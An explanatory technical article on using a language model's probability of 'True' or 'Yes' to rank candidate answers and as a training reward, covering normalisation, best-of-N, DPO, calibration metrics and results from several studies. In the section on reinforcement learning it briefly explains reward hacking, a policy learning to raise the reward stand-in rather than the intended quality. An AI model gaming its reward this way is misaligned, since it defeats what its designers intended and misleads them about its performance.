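# Using a Language Model's Truth-Judgment Probabilities to Rank Answers and as a Training Reward

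## What is a truth-judgment probability, and how does it become a score?

A truth-judgment probability is the probability that a language model assigns to the word "True" (or "Yes") when a prompt shows it a question with a proposed answer and asks whether the answer is correct. Calculating it requires no human marker or answer key. A system can use it to rank candidate answers and return the most promising one. It can also serve as a reward, the quantity that a training procedure pushes a model to increase. Both uses rest on the assumption that the probability is higher for correct answers than for wrong ones.

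The judge is the model that scores an answer, and it may be the same model that wrote the answer. Judging is reference-free when the judge has no access to the correct answer. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), a study from the AI company Anthropic, introduced the name P(True) for the truth-judgment probability a model gives to an answer it sampled itself. Much of the later work uses that study's prompt or a similar one.

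### Reading the score from the next token

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it computes a raw number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called the softmax turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one. Ordinarily the software then picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats. For a truth judgment it can stop at the end of the prompt and simply look at the probabilities for the next token. Here is the prompt of Kadavath and colleagues with a different question filled in:

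```
Question: What is the capital of Australia?
Proposed Answer: Canberra
Is the proposed answer:
(A) True
(B) False
The proposed answer is:
```

Kadavath and colleagues read the probabilities the model gave to the "(A)" and "(B)" options. They also tried longer prompts that began with solved examples or listed other answers the model had sampled for the same question.

Many later studies drop the letters and look at the words themselves. Suppose the judge gives "True" a probability of 0.56 and "False" 0.14, while the remaining 0.30 goes to tokens that are no verdict at all, such as "The" or a line break. The usual step is to throw the 0.30 away and rescale:

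score = P("True") / (P("True") + P("False")) = 0.56 / 0.70 = 0.80

*Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) uses exactly this formula, and *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) applies it to "Yes" and "No". The same 0.80 can be computed directly from the two logits. They differ by ln(0.56/0.14), or about 1.39, and the logistic function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) maps 1.39 to 0.80.

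Rescaling can change which answer ranks higher. If the judge puts 0.60 on "True" and 0.40 on "False" for a second answer, that answer beats the first by raw probability, 0.60 to 0.56, but loses after rescaling, 0.60 to 0.80. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) skips rescaling on the grounds that other tokens received negligible probability, which is reasonable when that is true.

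Another choice is how to count variants of the same word. A tokenizer, the component that cuts text into tokens, usually has separate entries for "True" and "true", and for each with a leading space. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (Phalod, 2026) adds up the probabilities of the variants. *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026) keeps only the most likely variant of "True" and of "False". Suppose the 0.56 above consists of 0.40 and 0.16, and the 0.14 consists of 0.12 and 0.02. Adding the variants gives 0.80 again, but keeping only the most likely ones gives 0.40/(0.40 + 0.12), or about 0.77.

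A worse problem arises when the judge's reply would not start with a verdict. A judge that assigns a probability of 0.002 to "True" and 0.0005 to "False" still gets a rescaled score of 0.80, although 99.75% of its probability is on other tokens. *Is model self-assessment enough for diverse LVLM ensembles?* (2026) therefore searches the judge's reply for a "True" or "False" token instead of relying on the first position. Software limits can also affect the score. *Know When You're Wrong* retrieves only the twenty most likely tokens and counts the probability of any other token as zero.

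The probability also depends on the wording of the instruction. Yeom and colleagues translated only the instruction that asks for the judgment, leaving each answer unchanged, and tested six languages on ten open-weight models. The translation shifted calibration error (defined below) by up to 0.04. They kept the English words "True" and "False" as the scored tokens because the translated words span more than one token in several of the other languages, so a first-token probability would have scored only the beginning of the word.

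The name P(True) does not always refer to the same method. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) uses it for a self-evaluation that the model reports in a second call, with no access to logits. Other studies keep only the judge's verdict, a single word or grade, and discard the probability behind it, so a judge returns "True" whether its probability is 0.51 or 0.99.

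### Judging an answer and generating it

A language model already assigns a probability to any answer it writes, which is the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens, each given the text before it. This product measures how likely the exact string is, so it depends on wording as much as on content. That is a reason to use a second prompt that asks the model whether the answer is true.

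*Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which GPT-3 is asked for the most populous nation in North America. Offered "USA" and "Canada", GPT-3 puts more probability on "USA". If "USA" is replaced with "U.S. of A.", "Canada" gets more probability, because "U.S. of A." is a rare string even though it names the right country. All the ways of writing the correct answer share a finite amount of probability. Longer answers also tend to get lower probability, because each additional token multiplies it by another factor below one. Phalod therefore compares truth judgments with two versions of the generation score, one that sums the tokens' log-probabilities and one that averages them.

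The difference between the probability of generating an answer and its truth-judgment probability is clearer when a question has many right answers. *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022) includes the request to name any prime number below 208, which has 46 correct answers. A model that spread its probability evenly over all 46 would generate each with a probability of about 0.02. Its truth-judgment probability for each could still be close to 1, because the prompt asks about one proposed answer at a time.

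When only one answer can be right, the scores of the competing answers should add up to at most 1, but nothing in the procedure ensures this. Matta and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each of 1,500 short factual questions from a Qwen reasoning model, had the same model judge them, and added up the scores of the distinct answers. The totals differed from 1 by an average of 4.1. Totals cannot be negative, so a difference that large means the judge often gave high scores to several incompatible answers at once. A score of 0.8 therefore does not by itself mean that an answer has an 80% chance of being right.

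A third quantity is confidence stated in words, as when a model writes "61%" or "medium confidence" after its answer. Lin and colleagues trained GPT-3 to do this. Because stated confidence is generated text, it can be collected from commercial models that don't expose their token probabilities. A truth-judgment probability comes from the model's distribution over next tokens, before any token is chosen. The two can disagree for the same model and answer.

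### Ranking and reward

The simplest way to use a score is best-of-N, which samples N answers to a question, scores each, and returns the highest-scoring one. *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues, 2024) defines best-of-N for any scoring function, so a truth-judgment probability can serve as the score. A judge used this way is often called a verifier, and some verifiers are specially trained on labelled answers. The main alternative is majority voting, also known as self-consistency, which ignores scores and returns the most frequent answer. A hybrid method adds up the scores for each distinct answer and returns the answer with the highest total. Suppose a model answers a sum three times, giving 12, 12 and 15, with scores of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.6. Best-of-3 returns 15. Majority voting returns 12, and so does the hybrid, by 0.7 to 0.6.

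Best-of-N leaves the model as it was, a point that Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, stresses when comparing it with training. Using the score as a reward changes the model. In reinforcement learning, the model in training is the policy. It samples answers to a batch of questions, the judge scores them, and an update to the policy's weights makes high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less so. The standard objective is

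average reward − β × (distance from the reference model)

where the reference model is a frozen copy, usually of the policy at its starting point, and the distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. A larger β holds the policy closer to where it began. The penalty is there because a reward is only a stand-in for what the designers want, and a policy can learn to raise the stand-in alone. That failure is reward hacking.

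Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced, needs no sampling during training. It works from a fixed set of answer pairs, each with one answer marked as preferred. In the original method people do the marking, but a judge can do it instead: sample two answers and prefer the one with the higher truth-judgment probability. Let w be the factor by which training has multiplied the probability of the preferred answer relative to the reference model, and l the same factor for the other answer. The loss, which training tries to reduce, is

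−ln σ(β ln w − β ln l)

At the start of training, w and l are both 1, so the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. If training doubles the preferred answer's probability and halves the other's, then at β = 0.5 the loss falls to about 0.41. The loss uses only the order of the two scores, not their values, so scores of 0.80 and 0.60 have the same effect on training as scores of 0.97 and 0.95.

### Discrimination and calibration

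A score can be good in two separate ways. The first is discrimination, which is how well the scores rank correct answers above wrong ones, regardless of their absolute values. It is usually measured by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which equals the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Suppose three correct answers score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two wrong ones score 0.6 and 0.3. The correct answer scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83, compared with 0.5 for random guessing.

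Best-of-N compares answers to the same question, but studies often compute AUROC over answers pooled from many questions, so a score can have a good AUROC and still pick wrong answers. For example, suppose an easy question has nine correct answers scored 0.90 and one wrong answer scored 0.95, while a hard question has one correct answer scored 0.10 and nine wrong answers scored 0.20. The pooled AUROC is 0.81, but best-of-10 picks a wrong answer both times. The AUROC is high because answers to the easy question score higher than answers to the hard one, even though wrong answers outscore correct ones within each question.

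A score is calibrated if it matches how often answers are right, so 80% of the answers that score 0.8 should be correct. Expected calibration error (ECE) is computed by sorting answers into bins by score, taking the gap between the average score and the share correct in each bin, and averaging the gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each bin. If ten answers score 0.8 and six are right, the gap is 0.2. If another ten score 0.3 and three are right, the gap is zero, and the ECE over all twenty is 0.1. Kadavath and colleagues use ten bins with equal numbers of answers, while Yeom and colleagues use fifteen bins of equal width. Because the choice of bins affects ECE, small differences in ECE between papers mean little.

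The Brier score is the average squared difference between the score and the outcome, counting a correct answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better. An answer with a score of 0.8 contributes 0.04 if it is right and 0.64 if it is wrong. A judge that always returns 0.5 gets a Brier score of 0.25, and the twenty answers above get 0.245, which is only slightly better. Because the Brier score depends on both discrimination and calibration, a poor result doesn't show which of them is weak.

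Good calibration does not imply an ability to rank answers, or vice versa. Matta and colleagues point out that a judge which gives every answer the same score, equal to the overall accuracy, has zero calibration error but cannot distinguish between answers. The opposite case, in which the scores rank answers but are poorly calibrated, matters more for training. For example, a judge might give 100 answers a score of 0.6, of which 60 are right, and another 100 a score of 0.7, of which 70 are right. Raising every 0.6 to 0.95 and every 0.7 to 0.97 would preserve the ranking but make the scores much higher than the accuracy.

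| | Original scores (0.60 and 0.70) | Squeezed scores (0.95 and 0.97) |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Expected calibration error | 0 | 0.31 |
| Brier score | 0.225 | 0.323 |

The order of the answers is unchanged, so best-of-N returns the same answers as before, and DPO would build the same pairs. But the probabilities are no longer calibrated, and the change immediately affects any system that relies on a cut-off. A system that accepts answers above 0.9 used to accept none of the 200 and now accepts them all, so its false-positive rate (the share of wrong answers it accepts) rises from zero to 100%.

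Squeezed scores also affect reinforcement learning, where the size of the gap between scores matters. Rafailov and colleagues restate the known result that the policy that maximizes the penalized objective above multiplies each answer's reference probability by e^(reward/β), then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. If two answers to the same question score 0.7 and 0.6, and β is 0.1, the odds of the higher-scoring answer rise by a factor of e, about 2.7. With the squeezed scores of 0.97 and 0.95, they rise by a factor of only 1.2.

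## Is the judge's probability a better score than its verdict?

Suppose a judge grades two answers on a scale from 1 to 5. For the first answer it puts probabilities of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3 on grades 3, 4 and 5. For the second it puts 0.3, 0.1 and 0.6 on grades 2, 3 and 4. The most likely grade is 4 both times, so the verdicts tie, even though the first answer has a 30% chance of a 5 and the second a 30% chance of a 2. A probability-weighted score uses that information. It multiplies each grade k by its probability and adds up the results:

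score = sum over all grades of k × P(k)

The first answer gets 3 × 0.1 + 4 × 0.6 + 5 × 0.3 = 4.2. The second gets 2 × 0.3 + 3 × 0.1 + 4 × 0.6 = 3.3.

The weighted score is the mean of the judge's distribution over grades, and the verdict is its mode. A yes/no question is a scale with two grades, 1 for "Yes" and 0 for "No", so its weighted score is P(Yes). Evidence about longer scales is therefore relevant to truth-judgment probabilities.

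In an early use of the method, Yang Liu, Dan Iter and colleagues (2023) introduced G-Eval, which grades generated text with GPT-4 and weights the grades by their probabilities. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) point out in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* that the G-Eval study did not compare this weighted mean with the mode, the most probable grade.

In theory, the choice depends on what counts as an error. Liu, James and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeMoE*, give the standard result that if the judge's probabilities are calibrated to the grades people give, the mean has the smallest expected squared error and the mode is most likely to be exactly right. For the second answer above, a guess of 4 is exactly right 60% of the time, but its expected squared error is 1.30, compared with 0.81 for a guess of 3.3. Ranking requires separating an answer that might deserve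 a 5 from one that might deserve a 2, which doesn't take exact matches.

A mean also treats grades as evenly spaced, so going from 2 to 3 counts as much as going from 4 to 5. And it can hide differences between distributions, since a judge that splits its probability equally between 1 and 3 gets the same mean as one that puts it all on 2. Neither problem arises with two grades, because P(Yes) determines the whole distribution.

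### Breaking ties

Wang, Zhang and Choi gave judges pairs of responses and checked how often the scores favoured the one that people preferred. A correct choice earned one point and a tie half a point. The pairs came from RewardBench (2,985 pairs covering chat, safety and reasoning) and MT-Bench (the 1,132 pairs on which human raters were unanimous). The judges were GPT-4o and three open-weight models of 7 or 8 billion parameters: Llama 3.1, Mistral and Prometheus 2, which is specialized for evaluation.

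Each judge worked in three formats: grading the responses separately from 1 to 9, grading both in one prompt, and simply naming the better one. It did so with and without a short explanation first. Across MT-Bench and the four parts of RewardBench, that makes 120 comparisons between the mean and the mode. The mean was more accurate in 92 of them. The comparisons share judges and response pairs, so they are not 120 independent tests, but some of the differences are large. These are the results for separate grading without explanations:

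| Judge and test set | Accuracy, most likely grade | Accuracy, weighted grade | Pairs tied on most likely grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, RewardBench | 84.0% | 88.0% | 17% |
| GPT-4o, MT-Bench | 80.5% | 83.2% | 21% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, RewardBench | 72.2% | 79.3% | 35% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MT-Bench | 71.9% | 81.5% | 45% |

Nearly all of the weighted grade's gain on RewardBench comes from ties. When the two responses in a pair had the same most likely grade, the weighted grade picked the preferred response 72% of the time for GPT-4o and 69% for Llama. On the other pairs, the two methods were within 0.2 points of each other. For GPT-4o, 17% of the pairs were tied. Getting 72% of these right, instead of receiving half credit for each, adds about 3.7 of the 4.0 points it gained.

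A finer grading scale does not make the verdict more accurate. When Wang, Zhang and Choi used grades from 1 to 99, GPT-4o's most likely grades still tied on 20% of RewardBench pairs, and accuracy fell to 81.7%. One likely reason is that GPT-4o favors round numbers. On MT-Bench, when it explained itself before grading, it gave a multiple of five an average probability of 0.036, but gave a number adjacent to a multiple of five only 0.002. Rounding the mean of the grade distribution to a whole number left ties on only 3% of pairs and reached 86.5% accuracy, so a system that needs whole-number grades can still benefit from the probabilities.

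Wang, Zhang and Choi also tested risk-averse scores, which penalize an answer for the chance that it is much worse than its mean grade. One version subtracts the lower semi-deviation, which measures how far the grades spread below the mean. This would lower the 4.2 above to about 3.8 and the 3.3 to about 2.6. On RewardBench it raised accuracy from 88.0% to 88.4% for GPT-4o and from 79.3% to 79.9% for Llama, but on MT-Bench it lowered Llama's accuracy by 0.1 points. Another version uses the first percentile of the distribution as the score, so even a 1% chance of a low grade makes the score low. With Llama on MT-Bench, this version was more accurate than the median (79.2% versus 73.9%), but not more accurate than the mean.

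These small gains do not carry over to truth judgments. If P(Yes) is p, subtracting the semi-deviation gives a score of p − p√(1−p), which rises whenever p rises, so the penalty can't change the ranking.

The mean had a smaller advantage when a strong judge saw both responses in one prompt. It raised GPT-4o's accuracy on RewardBench only from 87.4% to 87.6% when GPT-4o graded without giving an explanation. Probabilities helped more when a weak judge gave different verdicts depending on which response came first. Wang, Zhang and Choi had Llama judge every pair in both orders, calling the first response better, worse or equal each time. Accuracy was 56.7% when they combined the two verdicts and 73.1% when they added up the probabilities from both orders before choosing.

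When the judge graded answers separately and without explanations, the gains were particularly large on RewardBench's maths and code problems, at 7.7 points for GPT-4o and 17.1 for Llama. Grading these problems comes closest to judging truth, but the prompt still asked about overall quality, including helpfulness, depth and creativity as well as correctness.

### Choosing among accepted answers

Ties are a bigger problem in best-of-N, where many candidates can get the same verdict. Suppose a model answers a question correctly half the time, and a judge accepts 90% of its correct answers and 30% of its wrong ones. Then 0.45/(0.45 + 0.15), or 75%, of the accepted answers are right. A system that picks at random among them is right about 75% of the time, whether it draws ten samples or a thousand. Choosing the answer with the highest P(Yes) can do better if correct answers tend to get the top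 scores, but it can do worse if a few wrong answers get them.

*Tiny Inference-Time Scaling with Latent Verifiers* (Bucciarelli, Turri and colleagues, 2026) compared the two ways of choosing among generated images. Its verifiers were small language models fine-tuned to answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether an image matched its prompt. One received the finished picture through CLIP, a standard image encoder. Another received the compressed representation that the generator decodes into a picture. The third, the paper's proposed method, read the generator's internal activations partway through and so needed less computation. Every system had 1.1 seconds per prompt, so faster verifiers could examine more candidates.

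The test was GenEval, a benchmark that automatically checks whether an image contains the right objects in the right numbers, colours and positions. Without selection, the generator scored 71.6%.

| What the verifier reads | Candidates per prompt | Random choice among "yes" images | Highest-scoring image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished picture | 4 | 75.3% | 78.8% |
| Compressed representation | 7 | 72.2% | 74.7% |
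| Internal activations | 9 | 74.7% | 80.5% |

Selecting by the third verifier's verdict alone improved the result by 3.1 points over no selection, and using its probability added another 5.8. The difference was largest on hard prompts. Accuracy at matching colours to the right objects rose from 52.6% to 63.8%, while accuracy on single-object prompts was already 99.3%.

The score in this experiment was the probability of the word the verifier produced, negated if that word was "no". This gives the same ranking as P(Yes) as long as the verifier produces whichever of "yes" and "no" is more likely.

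The verifier that read finished pictures gave about 80% of images a score within 0.05 of 0 or 1, compared with about 60% for the one that read internal activations. Candidates are easier to rank when their scores are less bunched, which may explain why using probabilities instead of verdicts helped the second verifier more. But it also had nine candidates to choose from instead of four, so the comparison can't show which difference caused the larger gain.

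This is direct evidence for using a yes-probability in best-of-N, though it concerns images. Bucciarelli and colleagues trained the verifiers on labels from GenEval's own automatic checker, so the scores were tied unusually closely to the test. An untrained judge of factual answers lacks this advantage, and its P(Yes) may separate right answers from wrong ones much less well.

### Reasoning before the grade

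Many judges write an explanation before they give a grade, so the probability of each grade depends on which explanation the judge happens to write. Suppose a judge has a 50% chance of writing an explanation that points out an error in an answer, which leads to a P(True) of 0.05, and a 50% chance of writing one that doesn't mention the error, which leads to 0.95. The average over all possible explanations is 0.5. A judge that writes only one explanation will give either 0.05 or 0.95, and that number doesn't show that the other was equally likely.

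Wang, Zhang and Choi found that the judge's distribution over grades was narrower with an explanation than without one in every setting where they measured it. On RewardBench, with grades rescaled from 0 to 1, the standard deviation fell from 0.103 without an explanation to 0.039 with one for GPT-4o, and from 0.101 to 0.060 for Llama.

Explanations often lowered accuracy as well. In the two formats that used grades, the mean grade did better without an explanation in 30 of 40 comparisons. For responses graded separately on RewardBench, dropping the explanation raised the accuracy of the mean grade by an average of 6.5 points across the four judges, but that of the most likely grade by only 1.4. This difference is what one would expect if explanations mostly remove information that the verdict doesn't use. The small judges accounted for nearly all of the improvement. GPT-4o gained only 0.6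 points on RewardBench and lost 0.4 on MT-Bench.

Explanations did help small judges when the task was to name the better of two responses without grading them. Llama's weighted accuracy on RewardBench rose from 68.6% without an explanation to 74.2% with one, and Prometheus 2's on MT-Bench rose from 33.4% to 75.4%. Since 33.4% is worse than guessing, the format itself clearly caused Prometheus 2's poor result. That judge reached 81.6% without an explanation when it graded the responses separately. Wang, Zhang and Choi suggest that comparing two responses is harder for a small model, so the benefit of working through the comparison outweighs the lost spread. With explanations, GPT-4o lost 1.9 points on RewardBench and gained 1.4 on MT-Bench.

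Reasoning can still help a judge. Checking a long calculation takes intermediate steps, and a judge that must answer immediately can only use what it can work out before its first token. The experiments used judges from 2023 and 2024 and one prompt per format, which asked for a short explanation. They did not test a model that solves the problem itself before judging, or one that writes thousands of tokens of checks. They do show that the probability read after one explanation is a poor measure of the judge's uncertainty. Averaging over several sampled explanations can restore some of the spread in the probabilities while keeping the benefit of reasoning.

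### Contradictory judgments

A judge can grade answer A higher than answer B and then fail to choose A when it sees the two together. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song et al., 2025) argues that such contradictions come largely from discarding the judge's probabilities. It proves that two different distributions can have the same most likely grade but different means. For example, if a judge gives grades 4 and 3 probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 for one answer, and 0.6 and 0.4 for another, both verdicts are 4 but the means are 3.9 and 3.6. The mean can therefore preserve a difference that the verdict loses, but the proof does not show that this difference reflects the quality of the answers.

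The TrustJudge paper measured the contradictions on 10,800 pairs of responses to questions from MT-Bench and a harder set called ArenaHard. With plain grades from 1 to 5, GPT-4o contradicted itself on 28.0% of pairs and Llama 3.1 70B on 23.3%. Simple probability weighting in the style of G-Eval reduced these rates to 23.2% and 15.8%. The full TrustJudge method, which asks for grades out of 100 and rescales the probabilities to sum to one, reached 22.6% and 14.9%. Most of the improvement came from the weighting, since the additional steps removed only 0.4 to 1.6 percentage points across four judges.

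Anyone implementing the method should check the normalization, because the text of *TrustJudge* and its printed formula differ. The text describes converting the probabilities to logits and then applying the softmax, which rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. The formula applies the exponential function to the probabilities themselves. Since these all lie between 0 and 1, their exponentials differ by at most a factor of e, which pulls every score toward the middle of the scale. On a five-point scale, the 4.2 from the opening example would become about 3.2.

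The fall in contradictions also overstates the improvement in judging. The paper counts two equal grades as a contradiction whenever the direct comparison has a winner, so a method can lower the count just by producing fewer ties. A better test is how close the scores come to human-checked reference grades. On the five-point scale, the TrustJudge score was closer than the plain grade in roughly half of cases: 50.3% for GPT-4o, 51.8% for Llama 70B, 56.8% for Llama 8B and 45.4% for Llama 3B. In a separate breakdown by subject with three smaller judges, weighting did not reduce contradictions on maths questions, where they averaged 19.4% with plain grades and 19.6% with TrustJudge.

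The small reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B contradicted itself on 58.8% of pairs with plain grades, compared with 29.7% for the ordinary Llama 3.1 8B. TrustJudge reduced the reasoning model's rate only to 49.3%. The paper suggests that specialized training on maths had damaged the model's ability to judge, but one distilled model is not enough to show whether reasoning models in general have this problem.

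*TrustJudge* also used the scores to choose preference pairs for DPO. A Llama 3.1 8B model trained on pairs from weighted 100-point grades won 24.2% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of general instructions with GPT-4o as the judge. The same model trained on pairs from plain five-point grades won 20.9%. Correcting for response length reduced the difference to 1.4 points. The experiment changed the scale and the weighting together, so either could be responsible, and AlpacaEval measures a judge's preferences rather than truth.

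### Grade ranges and pooled judges

Weighted scores still depend on the scale in the prompt. Liu and colleagues tried ranges of 1–3, 1–5, 1–7, 1–10 and 1–100 with small judges on tasks that included summaries, dialogue and translation. They measured the Spearman correlation between the judge's scores and human ratings, which is 1 when the two orders match and 0 when they are unrelated. Across 30 combinations of judge and dataset, each range was best at least once. Weighted scores usually beat verdicts whatever the range. The count left out runs with undefined correlations, such as those in which a judge gave every answer the same grade.

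Choosing the scale on a separate set of labelled examples gave an average correlation of 0.187 on new examples, only slightly better than always using 1–10 (0.181). Always using 1–5 gave 0.149. A yes/no question removes the need to choose a scale, but its wording still has an effect.

JudgeMoE combines six small judges. For each answer, a small trained network gives every judge a weight. The system then takes a weighted geometric mean of the judges' probabilities for each grade, rescales the results, and computes the mean grade. Liu and colleagues also tested how much information such a combination needs. The correlation with human ratings was 0.263 with only the judges' verdicts, 0.310 with only the weighted scores, and 0.367 with both. Adding other summaries of the probabilities, such as their entropy, raised it to 0.378, a difference small enough to be chance.

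The full system averaged 0.383 across ten combinations of dataset and scale, compared with 0.304 for the same judges with equal weights and 0.341 for the best single judge in each combination. Its lead over the best single judge became statistically significant only after Liu and colleagues added six more combinations, and it averaged 0.039 across all sixteen.

With a geometric mean, one judge's very low probability can sharply lower the combined score. Suppose two judges give "True" a probability of 0.9 and a third gives it 0.001. The ordinary average is 0.60, but the equal-weight geometric mean, after rescaling, is 0.30. JudgeMoE had this problem with translations graded from 1 to 5, where its correlation was 0.038, compared with 0.141 for the best single judge. Keeping only the two best judges and retraining raised JudgeMoE's correlation to 0.165.

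Pooling also can't remove errors that the judges share. The average correlation between their errors was 0.78. At that correlation, a simple average of scores from six equally noisy judges reduces the error variance by less than a fifth, and an unlimited number of judges would reduce it by only 22%.

### Getting the probabilities

Anyone who runs an open-weight model can read its probabilities directly. Wang, Zhang and Choi made this easier by starting the judge's reply with words such as "Rating A:", so that the next token would be the grade. The OpenAI service they used returned log-probabilities for only the twenty most likely tokens. That is enough for "Yes" and "No", but when the judge used the 1–99 scale without explaining its grades, the grades among those twenty tokens accounted for only about 90% of the probability on average.

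When a service returns no log-probabilities, a system can sample the verdict repeatedly and use the share of "Yes" answers. If the model's probability of answering "Yes" is p, the standard error with n samples is √(p(1−p)/n), so twenty samples at p = 0.8 give a standard error of about 0.09. The sampling temperature, a setting that sharpens or flattens the distribution, has to be 1. A temperature of 0.5 would turn a probability of 0.8 into 0.94.

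Sampling is least useful for separating the very best candidates. If two answers have probabilities of 0.99 and 0.999, twenty samples of each will all be "Yes" about 80% of the time, so the answers will tie again. For a judge that explains itself first, however, sampling shows how the verdict varies between explanations, which a single log-probability misses. In the earlier example, where half of the explanations found the error, the share of "Yes" verdicts over many fresh explanations would be close to 0.5.

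## How well does P(True) separate a model's right answers from its wrong ones?

Language models not specially trained as verifiers usually give their right answers higher P(True) scores than their wrong ones, but the gap depends heavily on the model and the task. Recent studies of open-weight models report AUROCs between 0.69 and 0.87 on maths and trivia questions (random guessing would score 0.5). On questions about tables, and with very small models, P(True) can be little better than chance.

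### The first experiments

Kadavath and colleagues tested four pretrained models, with 800 million to 52 billion parameters, on five tasks: trivia (TriviaQA), filling in the last word of a passage (Lambada), arithmetic, school maths word problems (GSM8K) and short Python programs (HumanEval). Each model sampled answers and then judged them.

The 52B model's answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were far more likely to be right than its answers overall, and this gap grew with model size. The gap depends on where the scores fall relative to 0.5, as well as on how well they rank answers.

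When the prompt contained six general examples instead of examples from the task, almost all arithmetic answers scored above 0.5, so the 0.5 cut-off could filter out very little. P(True) was poorly calibrated in this zero-shot setting and typically close to 0.5, although the 52B model's right and wrong answers still got noticeably different scores. Adding 20 examples from the same task to the prompt, which requires knowing whether their answers are right, made the scores much better calibrated but did little to improve AUROC.

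Scores also improved when the prompt included five of the model's sampled answers, one of which was the answer being judged. If four of the five are 37, that is evidence against the fifth, 36. The gain was large on trivia, Lambada and arithmetic but smaller on word problems and programs, perhaps because two correct programs can look quite different, which makes agreement harder to see.

Agreement among repeated samples can also be misleading. In the trivia experiment in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, DeepSeek Flash made nine errors, and for four of them it gave the same wrong answer in all three further samples. Claude Sonnet 5 did this for two of its eight errors.

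### Adding "none of the above"

*Self-Evaluation Improves Selective Generation in Large Language Models* (Ren, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) reports an early comparison of self-evaluation with other scores. The goal was a system that withholds its least reliable answers, which requires a score that works across questions. The main test used Google's PaLM-2 Large on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions about common misconceptions. The model sampled four answers per question, each scoring method picked one, and the AUROC measured how well the method's score separated right picks from wrong ones.

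The probability of generating the answer had an AUROC of 0.40, so wrong answers tended to score higher than right ones. This is plausible because the test was built around false beliefs that people often repeat. P(Yes) did better, with an AUROC of 0.74.

Ren and colleagues also listed the sampled answers as lettered options and read the probability of each letter, which gave an AUROC of only 0.53. One problem is that the probability is divided among the options, so one can score well even if all of them are wrong. When they added a "none of the above" option and reduced the confidence in the chosen answer according to that option's probability, the AUROC rose to 0.73. Subtracting the "none of the above" probability from P(Yes) gave 0.75, slightly better than P(Yes) alone.

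Kadavath and colleagues found that a "none of the above" option harmed accuracy and calibration on multiple-choice tests, because their models were biased against choosing it. Ren and colleagues' method partly avoids this problem because it only needs the model to give that option more probability when the other options are bad, not to choose it.

Ren and colleagues also tested GPT-3, where P(Yes) had an AUROC of 0.48, no better than guessing. When they showed PaLM-2 the other sampled answers, its AUROC fell from 0.74 to 0.69, whereas comparison samples had helped in the Anthropic experiments. They had removed duplicate answers, so the list no longer showed which answer the model gave most often. That may explain the difference, though the models and tasks differed too.

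### Newer models

By November 2026, P(Yes) had become a baseline for other methods to beat. Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, had three open-weight models solve problems from GSM8K and MATH, a set of harder competition problems, and then judge their own solutions. *Know When You're Wrong* tested five models on GSM8K and TriviaQA. Both studies used P(Yes) rescaled against P(No), with these AUROCs:

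| Study | Model | GSM8K | MATH | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gulati and Wunder | Gemma 3 12B | 0.848 | 0.822 | – |
| Gulati and Wunder | Qwen2.5 7B | 0.873 | 0.848 | – |
| Gulati and Wunder | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.697 | 0.696 | – |
| *Know When You're Wrong* | Qwen3 4B | 0.773 | – | 0.829 |
| *Know When You're Wrong* | Qwen3 30B | 0.787 | – | 0.859 |
| *Know When You're Wrong* | Gemma 3 4B | 0.686 | – | 0.775 |
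| *Know When You're Wrong* | Gemma 3 12B | 0.801 | – | 0.814 |
| *Know When You're Wrong* | GLM-4 9B | 0.734 | – | 0.748 |

Within the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, the larger model was the better judge, but size explains little across families. For example, Qwen2.5 7B did far better than Llama 3.1 8B. The two studies' AUROCs for Gemma 3 12B on GSM8K differ by almost 0.05. The model gets only 6% or 7% of those problems wrong, so each AUROC is based on few wrong answers, and the studies used different prompts.

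Even with a good AUROC, most errors can go undetected when reviewers can check only a few answers. A reviewer who checked the 5% of Gemma 3 12B's GSM8K solutions with the lowest P(Yes) would catch 26% of the errors. With a perfect ranking, the reviewer would catch 82%.

The model's internal activations contain some of the information that P(Yes) misses. Gulati and Wunder used solutions labelled right or wrong to train a small classifier, called a probe, on the judge's activations just before it gave its verdict. The probe had a higher AUROC than P(Yes) in five of the six combinations of model and dataset. For Llama on MATH, its AUROC was 0.865, compared with 0.696 for P(Yes). With 5% of solutions sent for review, it caught 49% of Gemma's GSM8K errors. But a probe trained on one dataset and used on the other did worse than P(Yes) in five of six cases. The numerical precision of the weights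 and the length limit also differed between the datasets, so the cause is unclear.

Each model gave one solution per problem, so a score can do well just by recognizing hard problems. Gulati and Wunder also trained a detector on GSM8K using seven surface features, such as solution length and digit count. It reached AUROCs of 0.77 to 0.80 on MATH and beat Llama's own P(Yes). Pooling several answers per question hardly reduces the advantage of recognizing hard problems. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) studied a score based on token probabilities and found that 99% of the right–wrong pairs came from different questions. The AUROC was 0.80 for those pairs but only 0.58 for pairs from the same question.

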